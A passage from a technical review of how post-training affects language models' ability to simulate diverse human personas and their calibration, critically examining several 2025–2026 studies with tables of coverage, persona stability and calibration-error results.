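Whether a narrow default is a fault depends on what the user needs from a single answer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes several standards for representing different values. A model meets the standard of "Overton pluralism" if it presents every reasonable perspective on a subject, and "distributional pluralism" if its answers vary roughly as a population's do. An assistant that always gives the same two-sided account of abortion has almost no default spread, yet it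 can meet the Overton standard while failing the distributional one.

A balanced account is usually more useful to someone who asks once than the opinion of a random member of the public, but it is useless to a researcher simulating a thousand voters. The balance can also disappear when a user insists that the model pick a side. As Tam points out, tests that force a model to agree or disagree leave no room for a two-sided answer, and many findings that models lean left by default come from such tests.

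In creative work, each user may be happy with the image of a river. The sameness becomes a problem only when thousands of users receive that same image, so ratings of individual answers will not reveal it.

Advice is different because the best reply to one person may be wrong for another. A default that reassures nearly everyone will fail some of those who need a challenge, even if most readers like it. It is harder to estimate how many. Reddit users can upvote cruel or witty comments as well as wise ones, so the rate at which human commenters challenge each other may not be the right one. The best independent evidence is the raters' 56.3% preference for the more varied model's longer-term help, which suggests that the default has a real but modest fault.

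A narrow default also matters less if users can easily get something else by asking. *POW* (2025) mapped both the default political position of 27 models and the range of positions they would express. Newer models tended to have more left-leaning and liberal defaults, but they would also express a wider range of views. That range varied from 1% of the political map for DeepSeek-R1 to 67% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

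## How well trained models play characters on request

A model that will argue for many political positions on request may still be poor at playing people, who also differ in temperament, job and way of talking. A simulated crowd should vary in these about as much as a real one does. Xiao and colleagues tested this by having their 1,144 personas fill in the Big Five Inventory and comparing the results with the answers of 2,058 Americans. The questionnaire has 44 statements, each rated from 1 to 5, and measures five personality traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism. Each set of answers is a list of 44 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a 44-dimensional space. The people form one cloud of points, and each model's personas form another.

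### Comparing a simulated crowd with a real one

Coverage is the share of the human cloud that the personas reach. Around each person, draw a sphere that extends to that person's k-th nearest human neighbour, at distance rₖ. Then

coverage = the share of people whose nearest persona is no further away than rₖ.

The human cloud automatically scores 1.00 against itself, because each person's sphere contains that person's neighbours. A fresh sample of people would score lower. If k were 5, for example, 1,144 new people from the same population would cover about 89% of the spheres.

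The Hopkins statistic measures clumping. Scatter random probe points over the region that the personas span. Let u be the distance from a probe to the nearest persona, and w the distance from a randomly chosen persona to its nearest neighbour. With equal numbers of probes and chosen personas,

H = Σu / (Σu + Σw).

If the personas are scattered at random, u and w are about equal and H is about 0.5. If they form tight clusters, most probes land far from any persona, so u is much larger than w and H approaches 1. If they are evenly spaced, as on a grid, H is below 0.5.

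Local intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the personas vary in. Along a line, doubling the radius of a neighbourhood doubles the number of points inside it. On a flat sheet it quadruples the number, and in d dimensions it multiplies it by 2 to the power d. In high dimensions, therefore, most of a point's neighbours lie near the edge of its neighbourhood. The estimate for one point uses the distances r₁, r₂, … rₖ to its k nearest neighbours:

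dimension = −1 / (the average of ln(rᵢ / rₖ) for i from 1 to k − 1).

If the nearer neighbours are typically at 82% of the distance of the k-th neighbour, the dimension is about 5, and if they are at 93%, it is about 14.

The table gives all three measures for the questionnaire. Its last two columns show how well the personas' scores followed their assigned trait levels and how many standard deviations separated the scores of personas assigned high and low levels of a trait.

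| Population | Coverage | Hopkins | Dimension | Rank correlation | High–low gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
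| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Qwen3-4B has the best coverage, at 0.80, which is not far below what a second human sample might score. But its personas vary in only half as many dimensions as people do. Coverage can miss this difference. In an illustration by Xiao and colleagues, a single line threaded through a cloud of human data points has a coverage of 0.89.

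MiniMax-M2-Her's personas show no clumping and vary in more dimensions than people do, so it would look like the best model on those two measures alone. But its coverage is only 0.06, because almost all of that variety lies where there are hardly any people. Some of the variety is probably noise, since the personas only loosely followed their assigned traits, and random answers would also vary in many dimensions without clumping.

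CoSER-Llama-8B does badly on all three measures. It never used 2 or 4 as a rating, and 84% of its ratings were 3.

The experiment's design may partly explain the low dimensions in the rest of the table. Each persona description assigns a low, neutral or high level to each of the five traits that the questionnaire measures. A model that followed those five instructions perfectly and ignored the other 21 attributes would produce up to 243 clusters of answers in five dimensions. Seven of the eight models have a dimension between 4.6 and 7.3, so the other attributes seem to have added little. Human actors working from the same descriptions might also give answers with a lower dimension than people answering as themselves, so they would make a fairer comparison.

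When Xiao and colleagues increased the sample from 50 personas to 1,100, the models' coverage and dimension rose only slightly.

A model's performance on the questionnaire also does little to predict its performance on other tasks. On the 131 moral dilemmas, CoSER-Llama-8B used more of the rating scale than any other model, with an effective number of 4.3 options out of 5, compared with 1.2 for Qwen3-4B. On 17 dilemmas, all of Qwen3-4B's personas gave the same rating. This task had no human comparison, and the prompt told each persona to judge as "an impartial, third-person observer". That instruction encourages similar answers, which may help explain why political ideology accounted for so little of the variance.

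When the personas introduced themselves, 89% mentioned their gender and 86% their country, but only 30% mentioned their age and 23% their social class. The researchers counted these mentions by keyword, which misses personas who convey class through a job or a neighbourhood.

### Fidelity and caricature

The models that followed the assigned traits most closely also exaggerated them most. All five models with a rank correlation above 0.9 separated high and low personas by at least 7.7 standard deviations, while the other three separated them by 4.2 or less. Xiao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between fidelity and diversity.

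A model can achieve high fidelity with less exaggeration. With only three assigned levels, ties limit the rank correlation to about 0.94 if the levels are equally common, so Qwen3-32B put its personas in almost perfect order. A normal distribution split into thirds, with its gap of about four, would also give a correlation of about 0.94. A model could therefore follow its instructions perfectly and keep a natural spread within each level, although none of these models did.

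Low fidelity does not make a crowd more realistic either. MiniMax-M2-Her followed its instructions least and had by far the lowest coverage. Written reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B had the same correlation and coverage with reasoning switched off, and its gap fell only from 13.7 to 12.2.

### Further training in role-play

The study's comparisons measure what happens when developers give an existing assistant further training in role-play. The study includes no base models, so it cannot show whether the initial training that turns a text predictor into an assistant reduces the range of characters a model can play.

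CoSER-Llama-8B is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning on dialogue from literary characters. This training cut coverage from 0.47 to 0.16 and increased clumping. It also narrowed the gap between high and low personas, but the rank correlation fell as well, so the personas became less distinct without becoming more lifelike.

A second series starts from Qwen3-32B and adds role-play SFT to make CoSER-Qwen-32B, then reinforcement learning to make HER-32B. Coverage fell at each step, from 0.64 to 0.56 to 0.38. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning moved the simulated population further from real people.

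That conclusion is too broad, because other measures moved towards the human values in the same step. The Hopkins statistic fell from 0.72 to 0.65, the dimension rose from 4.6 to 6.8, and the effective number of rating options rose from 2.35 to 3.58, close to the human value of 3.69. The step also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Xiao and colleagues trained CoSER-Qwen-32B themselves to approximate HER-32B's intermediate stage, so the two models may differ in other ways.

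### Base and post-trained models compared

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, compared base models with post-trained ones. They began with personas defined only by age and gender, then added education, a decision-making style and a background. One of the most detailed personas, for example, could be a woman aged 25 to 34 who has a PhD, likes taking risks and works as a professional in a city. The models answered 72 questions about advertising, websites and personal values as each persona.

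The researchers then recorded the network's final-layer hidden states, the lists of numbers from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. Averaging these over all the answers gave one vector v for each persona. Persona distance is the average distance between these vectors:

persona distance = the mean of ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖ over all pairs of personas.

If each new attribute made personas more distinct, this distance should grow, or at least not shrink. It shrank in every model.

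| Model | Age and gender | + education | + decision style | + background | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | −23% |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 7.8 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | −54% |
| Qwen-72B, base | 9.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Qwen-72B, post-trained | 14.4 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 5.9 | −59% |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B, base | 8.2 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 5.8 | −29% |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B, post-trained | 14.2 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 6.4 | −55% |

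Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this shrinkage "persona manifold collapse" and conclude that alignment training amplifies it. The distances between personas did fall by a larger percentage in the post-trained models, but mainly because they started much higher. With the richest descriptions, the post-trained models' personas were about as far apart as the base models', or slightly further. If distance measures separation, post-training greatly increased the separation between simple personas and left the separation between detailed ones about the same.

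The size of the fall in Qwen-72B is also uncertain. One of the paper's captions gives a distance of 9.79, not 5.90, for the post-trained model with the richest descriptions in the table. If the caption is correct, the fall would be 32%, about the same as in the base model.

Longer prompts don't seem to be the cause. The researchers described the same attributes in prompts of 12 to 2,050 tokens, and the distance in post-trained Qwen-72B varied between 9.9 and 15.4 with no steady decline. Wording and format alone can therefore move the measure by several points, so small differences between models mean little.

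In a separate test, simulated readers with simple personas, defined by age and gender, were 70% accurate at predicting whether a marketing email would get many clicks, compared with 59% for detailed customer profiles and 50% for a model with no persona. The detailed profiles described a brand's ideal customers rather than ordinary demographic groups, so the two kinds of persona differed in more than their level of detail.

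### Whether hidden-state distance measures behaviour

The distance between personas' hidden states only matters here if distant personas also behave differently. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) tested this in *PersonaManifold*, using three post-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how about 2,000 personas responded to 150 questions about choices, values and situations. They then assembled 10,000 triplets, each with one persona, a second that behaved much like it and a third that behaved very differently. The third had to be at least three times as far from the first in behaviour as the second was.

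This should have been an easy test, but ordinary straight-line distance identified the similar persona only 61 to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A distance that followed chains of neighbouring personas, and counted common kinds of variation as short steps, was right 66 to 68% of the time.

Xu and colleagues used a middle layer that had done well in a preliminary version of the test, while Bhattacharyya and colleagues used the final layer of mostly larger models, where the accuracy may differ. Still, a measure this weakly related to behaviour is poor evidence that a model has lost the ability to play distinct characters. Straight-line distance also depends on the overall size of the numbers in the hidden states, which training can change without affecting behaviour, and this is a reason to distrust both the apparent gain in separation for simple personas and the apparent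 collapse.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also measured behaviour directly. They had the models play pairs of demographic groups that disagreed strongly with each other in real surveys, then correlated the human disagreement with the difference between the models' answers. A model that reproduced the pattern of human disagreement would score close to 1.

| Model | Opinions, base | Opinions, post-trained | Moral dilemmas, base | Moral dilemmas, post-trained |
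|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.14 | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.29 |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B | −0.26 | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.30 |

No post-trained model did better than its base version, which is more relevant evidence of harm than the hidden-state distances. But the effect is modest, and the base models also did badly. Selecting only pairs with strong disagreement narrows the range of human scores, which tends to weaken any correlation. The two LLaMA results for opinions agree to four decimal places, which may be a copying error. Correlation also shows only whether the right groups differ most, so a model that exaggerated every difference could still score well.

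Base models often fail to follow instructions to play someone, so a better way to compare them with post-trained models is to show both examples of a person's answers. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave base and post-trained models a short description of a task followed by examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers, and had them predict the next answer. They tried three prompt formats for the post-trained models and kept the best result. In 76 comparisons across three model families, post-training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 and significantly increased it in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, a task close to what post-training rewards.

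The loss was specific to tasks that required adapting to someone or something new. In 24 comparisons on ordinary knowledge and reasoning tests, post-training reduced accuracy in only 2. Some losses were small. In the World Values Survey, where the models saw up to 21 of a person's earlier answers, accuracy fell by 0.5 to about 2 percentage points.

Sorensen and colleagues then trained the base models by SFT on data from more than 40 sources, much of which consisted of sets of answers from individual people. In 15 comparisons on new multiple-choice tasks, the resulting models matched the base models' accuracy in 10, beat it in 3 and fell short in 2. SFT can therefore preserve a model's ability to adapt to an individual. But the training data contained no assistant-style conversation, so these results don't show that a model can become a good assistant and keep that ability.

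### Correct answers as a filter on style

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that RLVR could weaken role-play, even though its reward ignores how the model speaks, because rewarding correct answers also favours the ways of speaking that tend to accompany them.

To formalise this, they divide each output into a style s and a line of reasoning. They assume that a persona prompt changes which styles are likely, but not how well the model reasons within each style. Let x be the problem, and μ(s, x) the probability that the starting model solves it when using style s. As with personas, a style's new share at the KL-regularised optimum is proportional to its old share times a multiplier, the average of exp(r/β) over its outputs. With rewards of 1 and 0, the multiplier is

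μ × e^(1/β) + (1 − μ) × 1 = 1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ.

Suppose a model is equally likely to write like a textbook, which gets 80% of answers right, or like a small child, which gets 20% right. With β = 1, the multipliers are about 2.37 for the textbook style and 1.34 for the childlike style, which gives them shares of 64% and 36%. As β shrinks towards zero, the ratio of the multipliers approaches the ratio of the success rates, 4 to 1, so the childlike style never falls below a 20% share, and it would disappear only if it never got an answer right.

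The filter is therefore fairly mild for any style that sometimes works. A larger loss would have to come from something the formula leaves out, such as drift when training has no effective KL penalty. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that real models do not separate style from reasoning so neatly. A model playing a small child, for example, may change what it appears to know as well as its tone.

### What the persona stability score rewards

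To measure how much a requested persona affects problem-solving, Oh and colleagues define the persona stability score:

PSS = accuracy with the worst persona / accuracy with the best persona.

A score of 1 means that the model solves problems equally well as any persona. If training includes persona prompts, the theory predicts that the score will rise. A persona that starts with accuracy μ ends with

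e^(1/β) μ / (e^(1/β) μ + 1 − μ).

If the worst and best personas start at 20% and 80%, the score is 0.25. At the optimum with β = 1, they reach about 40% and 92%, and the score is 0.44. With β = 0.2, they reach 97.4% and 99.8%, and the score is 0.98.

A high score is useful to someone who wants correct answers whatever the prompt, but it can mean that the model ignores its persona. The 16 test personas include a kindergartener who has just learned numbers and someone "dumb and lazy". A model that solves competition problems equally well as a kindergartener and as a mathematician is stable, but it plays the kindergartener badly. The score is also uninformative on very hard tests, because it drops to zero if any persona solves nothing.

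Oh and colleagues first compared published models. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the Qwen3 models scored between 0.88 and 0.97, the Llama models between 0.50 and 0.93, and the Gemma 3 models between 0.50 and 0.92. The researchers associate the high Qwen3 scores with RLVR, but only the largest of the five Qwen3 models, with 32 billion parameters, was trained with RLVR. The other four learned from larger models' outputs. The families also differ in their data, overall accuracy and model sizes, and larger models tend to score higher within a family. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of RLVR.

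Their first test of role-play has a similar problem, because the two models it compares differ in far more than RLVR. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the RLVR-trained Qwen3-32B each wrote solutions as a kindergartener, and a judge model rated Llama's more childlike in 50% of cases and less childlike in 33%.

### Mixing personas into the training

The controlled experiment is more informative because every version starts from the same model and trains on the same grade-school mathematics problems. The starting model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has already been post-trained, although Oh and colleagues call it "base". The experiment therefore measures what additional training does to an assistant, as do the role-play comparisons by Xiao and colleagues.

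In persona-mixed training, the program adds a randomly chosen persona to each problem as a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's message. The 25 training personas include a detective, a Zen master and an anxious person, and none of the 25 appears in the tests. The reward still depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

The role-play scores come from PersonaGym, a test that rates performances from 1 to 5. Its consistency score measures whether the model keeps to its assigned identity when asked about it, and its linguistic habits score measures whether the model talks as that character would.

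| Further training | MATH500 accuracy | PSS | Role-play consistency | Linguistic habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 0.62 | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| SFT | 34.6% | 0.81 | 2.53 | 2.31 |
| SFT with personas, plain answers | 34.2% | 0.88 | 2.88 | 2.41 |
| SFT with personas, answers in character | 37.4% | 0.59 | 3.31 | 2.25 |
| RLVR | 46.8% | 0.68 | 3.06 | 2.13 |
| RLVR with personas | 47.1% | 0.82 | 3.41 | 2.44 |

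SFT damaged role-play consistency more than RLVR did. It also raised the stability score more, even though the model became worse at mathematics, so that score can be misleading on its own. The SFT model had learned to write plain worked solutions and wrote them whatever persona the prompt requested.

The effect of RLVR on consistency is too small to be sure of. The published averages could all have come from 32 whole-number ratings, one from each of two judges for each of 16 personas. If the researchers calculated them that way, the fall in consistency from 3.19 to 3.06 is a total of four points across the 32 ratings. The fall in linguistic habits is larger, at about ten points, and is better evidence that RLVR weakened the characters' voices. The average of all five PersonaGym scores rose slightly, from 2.76 to 2.79, because RLVR raised the other three, which measure choosing actions that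 suit the persona, explaining those actions, and avoiding offensive replies when provoked.

Mixing personas into training brought linguistic habits back to the starting level and raised consistency by 0.35 points compared with ordinary RLVR. This is a promising result from a short training run that updated only a small set of added parameters. However, on the much harder AIME 2024 problems, persona-mixed training averaged 3.8% accuracy, compared with 5.8% for ordinary RLVR. Its role-play consistency was also only slightly higher than that of SFT on answers that another model had rewritten in character.

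The style filter does not explain why role-play improved, because even with a kindergartener prompt in training, a reward for correct answers would still favour the least childlike ways of solving the problem. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover role-play. The KL penalty may explain the improvement. In ordinary RLVR, it keeps the model close to its starting behaviour only on prompts without personas. When the training prompts include personas, it also keeps the model close to how it originally played them.

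The sample answers show how hard it is to judge success. The prompt asked the models to answer as a kindergartener and give the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) "in simplest radical form". The starting model replied that its teacher had only taught it the numbers 1 to 10. The RLVR model began the same way, then used Pythagoras' theorem and stopped at √117. The persona-mixed model applied the distance formula and reached the correct 3√13, crediting a friend with the simplification. Oh and colleagues regard this last answer as the best balance of character and correctness. It is the best answer for a user who wants a maths problem solved in a playful voice, but the starting model's refusal is more convincing for a user simulating a classroom.

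### When an ordinary prompt is too weak

A model may fail to play a character because of the prompt, not because it has lost the character. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, had post-trained models answer grade-school mathematics problems as strong and weak students. Qwen-2.5-14B answered 92.5% of the problems correctly as a strong student and 91% as a weak one. A persona stability score based on these two personas would be 0.98, even though the model hardly acted the weak student.

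They then amplified the effect of the system prompt. At each step, the program runs the model twice, once with the persona prompt and once with a standard assistant prompt. Each run gives every possible next token a score, and the program converts the following combination into probabilities:

persona score + α × (persona score − assistant score).

With α = 0, the method is ordinary prompting. A positive α favours tokens that the persona prompt makes more likely than the assistant prompt does. With α = 2, Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy when playing a weak student fell to 11%. The method also made the model's writing better suited to the character's age. When it wrote as people aged 6 to 25, its average error in reading level fell from 3.4 school grades to 1.8.

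The model could still behave differently as a weak student, but an ordinary prompt had too little influence to make it do so. This fits the view of the assistant as a strong prior. Tests that use one plain prompt per persona, as most of the studies here do, can therefore underestimate the range of personas a model can express.

However, low accuracy alone does not make a convincing weak student, because real pupils make characteristic mistakes. Dong and colleagues measured only whether the answers were right. Strong amplification also lowered the model's accuracy as a strong student from 92.5% to 75.5%, so some of its errors as a weak student may come from general damage to the output.

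Some post-trained models don't need the amplification. With an ordinary system prompt, Olmo-3.1-32B scored 89% when playing a strong student and 19% when playing a weak one. A model can therefore still perform below its ability on request after SFT, DPO and RLVR.

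## How calibration changes

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a model gives and how often those outcomes occur. For questions with a right answer, researchers compare a model's confidence with how often it is right, which we can call calibration to correctness. For models that imitate people, they compare the spread of the model's replies with the spread of real people's replies, which we can call calibration to a population. A doctor who is right 80% of the time when 80% confident in a diagnosis is calibrated to correctness, but that doctor's answers would poorly represent the range of answers a group of patients would give.

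### Measuring confidence in an answer

The usual measure of calibration to correctness is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts N answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers n in its bin:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × | accuracy − average confidence |, summed over all bins.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 100 with 60% confidence, and 60 answers in each group are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 for the 90% answers and zero for the 60% answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

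A low ECE does not make confidence informative. If the model gave all 200 answers with 60% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use its confidence to find the wrong answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) also points out that ECE depends on how the researcher chooses the bins, and discusses two other common measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It is 0.285 in the example, and would be 0.24 if every answer had 60% confidence. AUROC is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. In the example it is 0.5, no better than chance, because both groups are equally accurate. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it would stay the same if the model added five points to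 every confidence.

A model's confidence can be measured by the probability it assigns to its answer's tokens, by a number it writes, such as "80% sure", or by the share of repeated attempts that reach the same answer. This last measure depends on the wording of the question, and Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping from Meaning* that it was a better guide to which answers were right when they spread the samples over several paraphrases. These measures can give different results for the same model, so anyone who claims that a model is well calibrated should say which one they used.

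### From base model to assistant

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) made the effect of post-training on calibration widely known. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but its calibration worsened after post-training, which included RLHF. Developers have seldom published such comparisons since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine more recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

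Outside researchers can still test models with public weights. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They recorded the probability of each answer letter and calculated ECE over all four options. To separate the effects of training and format, they tested the post-trained models with both the base models' plain prompt and the usual chat format.

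| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22, and more than four-fifths of that rise was already present with the plain prompt. Accuracy improved by about five points over the same comparison, even though the models became worse at judging how often they were right.

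The comparison covers all of post-training, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work that found causes of miscalibration in more than one stage. Zhu and colleagues (2023) attributed much of it to instruction tuning and synthetic data. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that the reward models used in RLHF often score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct, which would directly train a model to be overconfident.

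Calibration error was much larger for stated confidence. When the researchers showed a model each of the four options in turn and asked how likely that option was to be correct, the ECE was 0.17 to 0.52 for the base models and 0.41 to 0.71 for the post-trained models in chat format. The design explains part of this, since only one option in four is correct and a model that gave every option 80% confidence would have an ECE of 0.55. Still, the base models' good calibration does not extend from their token probabilities to the percentages they write.

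Confidence also depended on who had supposedly given the answer. The researchers placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked the post-trained model how likely it was to be right. Average stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher for answers in the assistant's turn, and 27 points higher when the model chose from phrases such as "very high". The effect was very small in Llama 3.1 70B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend showing a model its own answers as if the user had given them, which lowered the ECE in nearly every case. But there were three wrong options for every right one, so lowering confidence in every answer will improve the ECE. The benefit may be smaller for the answers a model would actually choose.

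### What a right-or-wrong reward teaches

Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right, and the model also states a confidence c. Under RLVR, its expected reward is p whatever c is, so writing "99% sure" gets the same expected reward as writing "60% sure". Stated confidence can therefore drift during training. If high confidence tends to accompany correct answers, reinforcing those answers also reinforces the high confidence.

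The reward favours token probabilities that are overconfident. Suppose that, for a type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A calibrated model gives A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, so its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that always gives A has an expected reward of 0.60. By the formula for the KL optimum, a penalty with β = 0.2 would raise the probability of A from 60% to 80%, and β = 0.02 would raise it above 99.99%, although A would still be right only 60% of the time.

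*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* proves a related result about why improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration. If a model is overconfident and its more confident attempts are more often correct, a small change that raises accuracy tends to raise confidence too, while better calibration requires lowering it. The result concerns only the direction of small changes, so it doesn't rule out a model that is both accurate and calibrated.

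The paper also reports an ECE above 0.3 for every "base" model it tested before RLVR. "Base" here means the models its own training starts from, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are all already post-trained assistants. The test questions came from the AMC mathematics competitions and were much harder than MMLU's. These differences may explain why the result seems to contradict the MMLU results. On the 2023 and 2024 competitions, Qwen3-8B's ECE was 0.20 and 0.33 when measured from the probability of its output, and 0.37 and 0.49 when measured from its stated confidence, so a figure above 0.3 fits stated confidence better.

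Test difficulty matters because these models nearly always state high confidence. Qwen3-8B answered 83% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, and its stated confidence had an error of 0.12. On the AIME 2024 competition, it answered 26% correctly and the error was 0.53. Both these results and those of the MMLU study can be right, because the MMLU study used true base models, easier questions and the probabilities of single letters.

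### What RLVR does to models that are already overconfident

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during RLVR training. But across five mathematics tests, the ECE based on output probabilities fell from 0.31 to 0.25, because accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. The paper's claim that RLVR made overconfidence worse is based on a different measure, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and which rose from 0.31 to 0.36. By the published formula, this measure is one part of ECE and cannot exceed it, but 0.36 is larger than 0.25, so the researchers must have calculated it some other way. For stated confidence, the measure fell from 0.43 to 0.36, so the evidence for worsening is mixed.

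In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with RLVR on mathematics and measured its stated confidence on 16 tests. The ECE fell slightly on mathematics, from 0.34 to 0.32, but rose from 0.47 to 0.52 on eight non-mathematics tests, where accuracy had dropped. RLVR seems mostly to leave an overconfident model overconfident, and the ECE shifts as accuracy changes. These experiments all start from assistant models, so they do not show what RLVR would do to a well-calibrated base model.

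### Confidence levels the model never tries

Adding a reward for calibration may not be enough, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already samples. Wang and colleagues drew ten answers to each training question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of the answers, and they stated high confidence for most of their wrong answers too.

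The push towards any confidence value is provably proportional to how often the model states it, the same multiplier that lets common answers outgrow rare ones in ordinary reward training. Suppose a model's answers are right 60% of the time, and it writes "95%" in 99 answers out of 100 and "60%" in the other one. Under a reward based on the Brier score, the push towards "60%" is 25 times weaker than it would be if the model wrote each number half the time. Training with such a reward lowered Qwen3-8B's average error, but mainly because the model shifted between a few numbers it used often. It was right 39% less often on one mathematics test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 10% lower.

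The same problem affects token probabilities when a model reasons before it answers. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models, using commonsense questions and questions about whether a text was safe. The final answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 95 to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and task. They conclude that RLVR has no calibrated responses to reinforce. That is true, but a right-or-wrong reward would not favour such responses even if they existed.

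To find out where the certainty came from, they replaced each model's reasoning with reasoning from another question in the same dataset that supported a different answer. The answer changed in 92 to 100% of cases, and the models were almost as certain of the new one. The final token apparently just copies the conclusion of the reasoning. Any remaining doubt would have to show up earlier, as variation in the reasoning the model produces. Agreement between samples could detect such doubt, but the probability of the last token would not.

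### Restoring calibration

The calibration reward that Wang and colleagues tested is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), from Damani and colleagues. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (c − z)².

A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99, and a wrong one scores -0.81. If the answer is right 60% of the time, stating 90% confidence scores 0.27 on average and stating 60% scores 0.36. Stating the true probability gives the highest average score.

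Wang and colleagues added a round of SFT before the reinforcement learning to get the model to try a wider range of confidence values. They sampled 50 answers per question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 attempts succeed, the target is 0.8 for the right answers and 0.3 for the wrong ones. The training set contained equal numbers of answers for each target value, and the model imitated the reasoning only from right answers.

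| Further training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.34 | 45.4% | 0.47 |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.32 | 43.9% | 0.52 |
| Confidence SFT | 58.5% | 0.14 | 46.4% | 0.25 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.31 |
| Confidence SFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.18 |

Confidence SFT alone more than halved the error on mathematics. On the other tests, its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model became less confident there, but its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. Combining confidence SFT with RLCR raised the AUROC to 0.71.

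RLCR did not reduce accuracy here, although *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward forces a trade-off. In that paper's tests, RLCR reached 56.5% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for a method that rewards answer tokens and confidence tokens separately. In tests by Wang and colleagues, that method was no more accurate than RLCR on mathematics, so the trade-off seems to depend on the details of training.

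Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make the cleanest comparison of algorithms in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained copies of one post-trained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with SFT, DPO or the RLVR algorithm GRPO, on identical data from seven tasks. The data included questions about whether a given answer was correct. They measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, or to "Yes" and "No" when it judged its own work.

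| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
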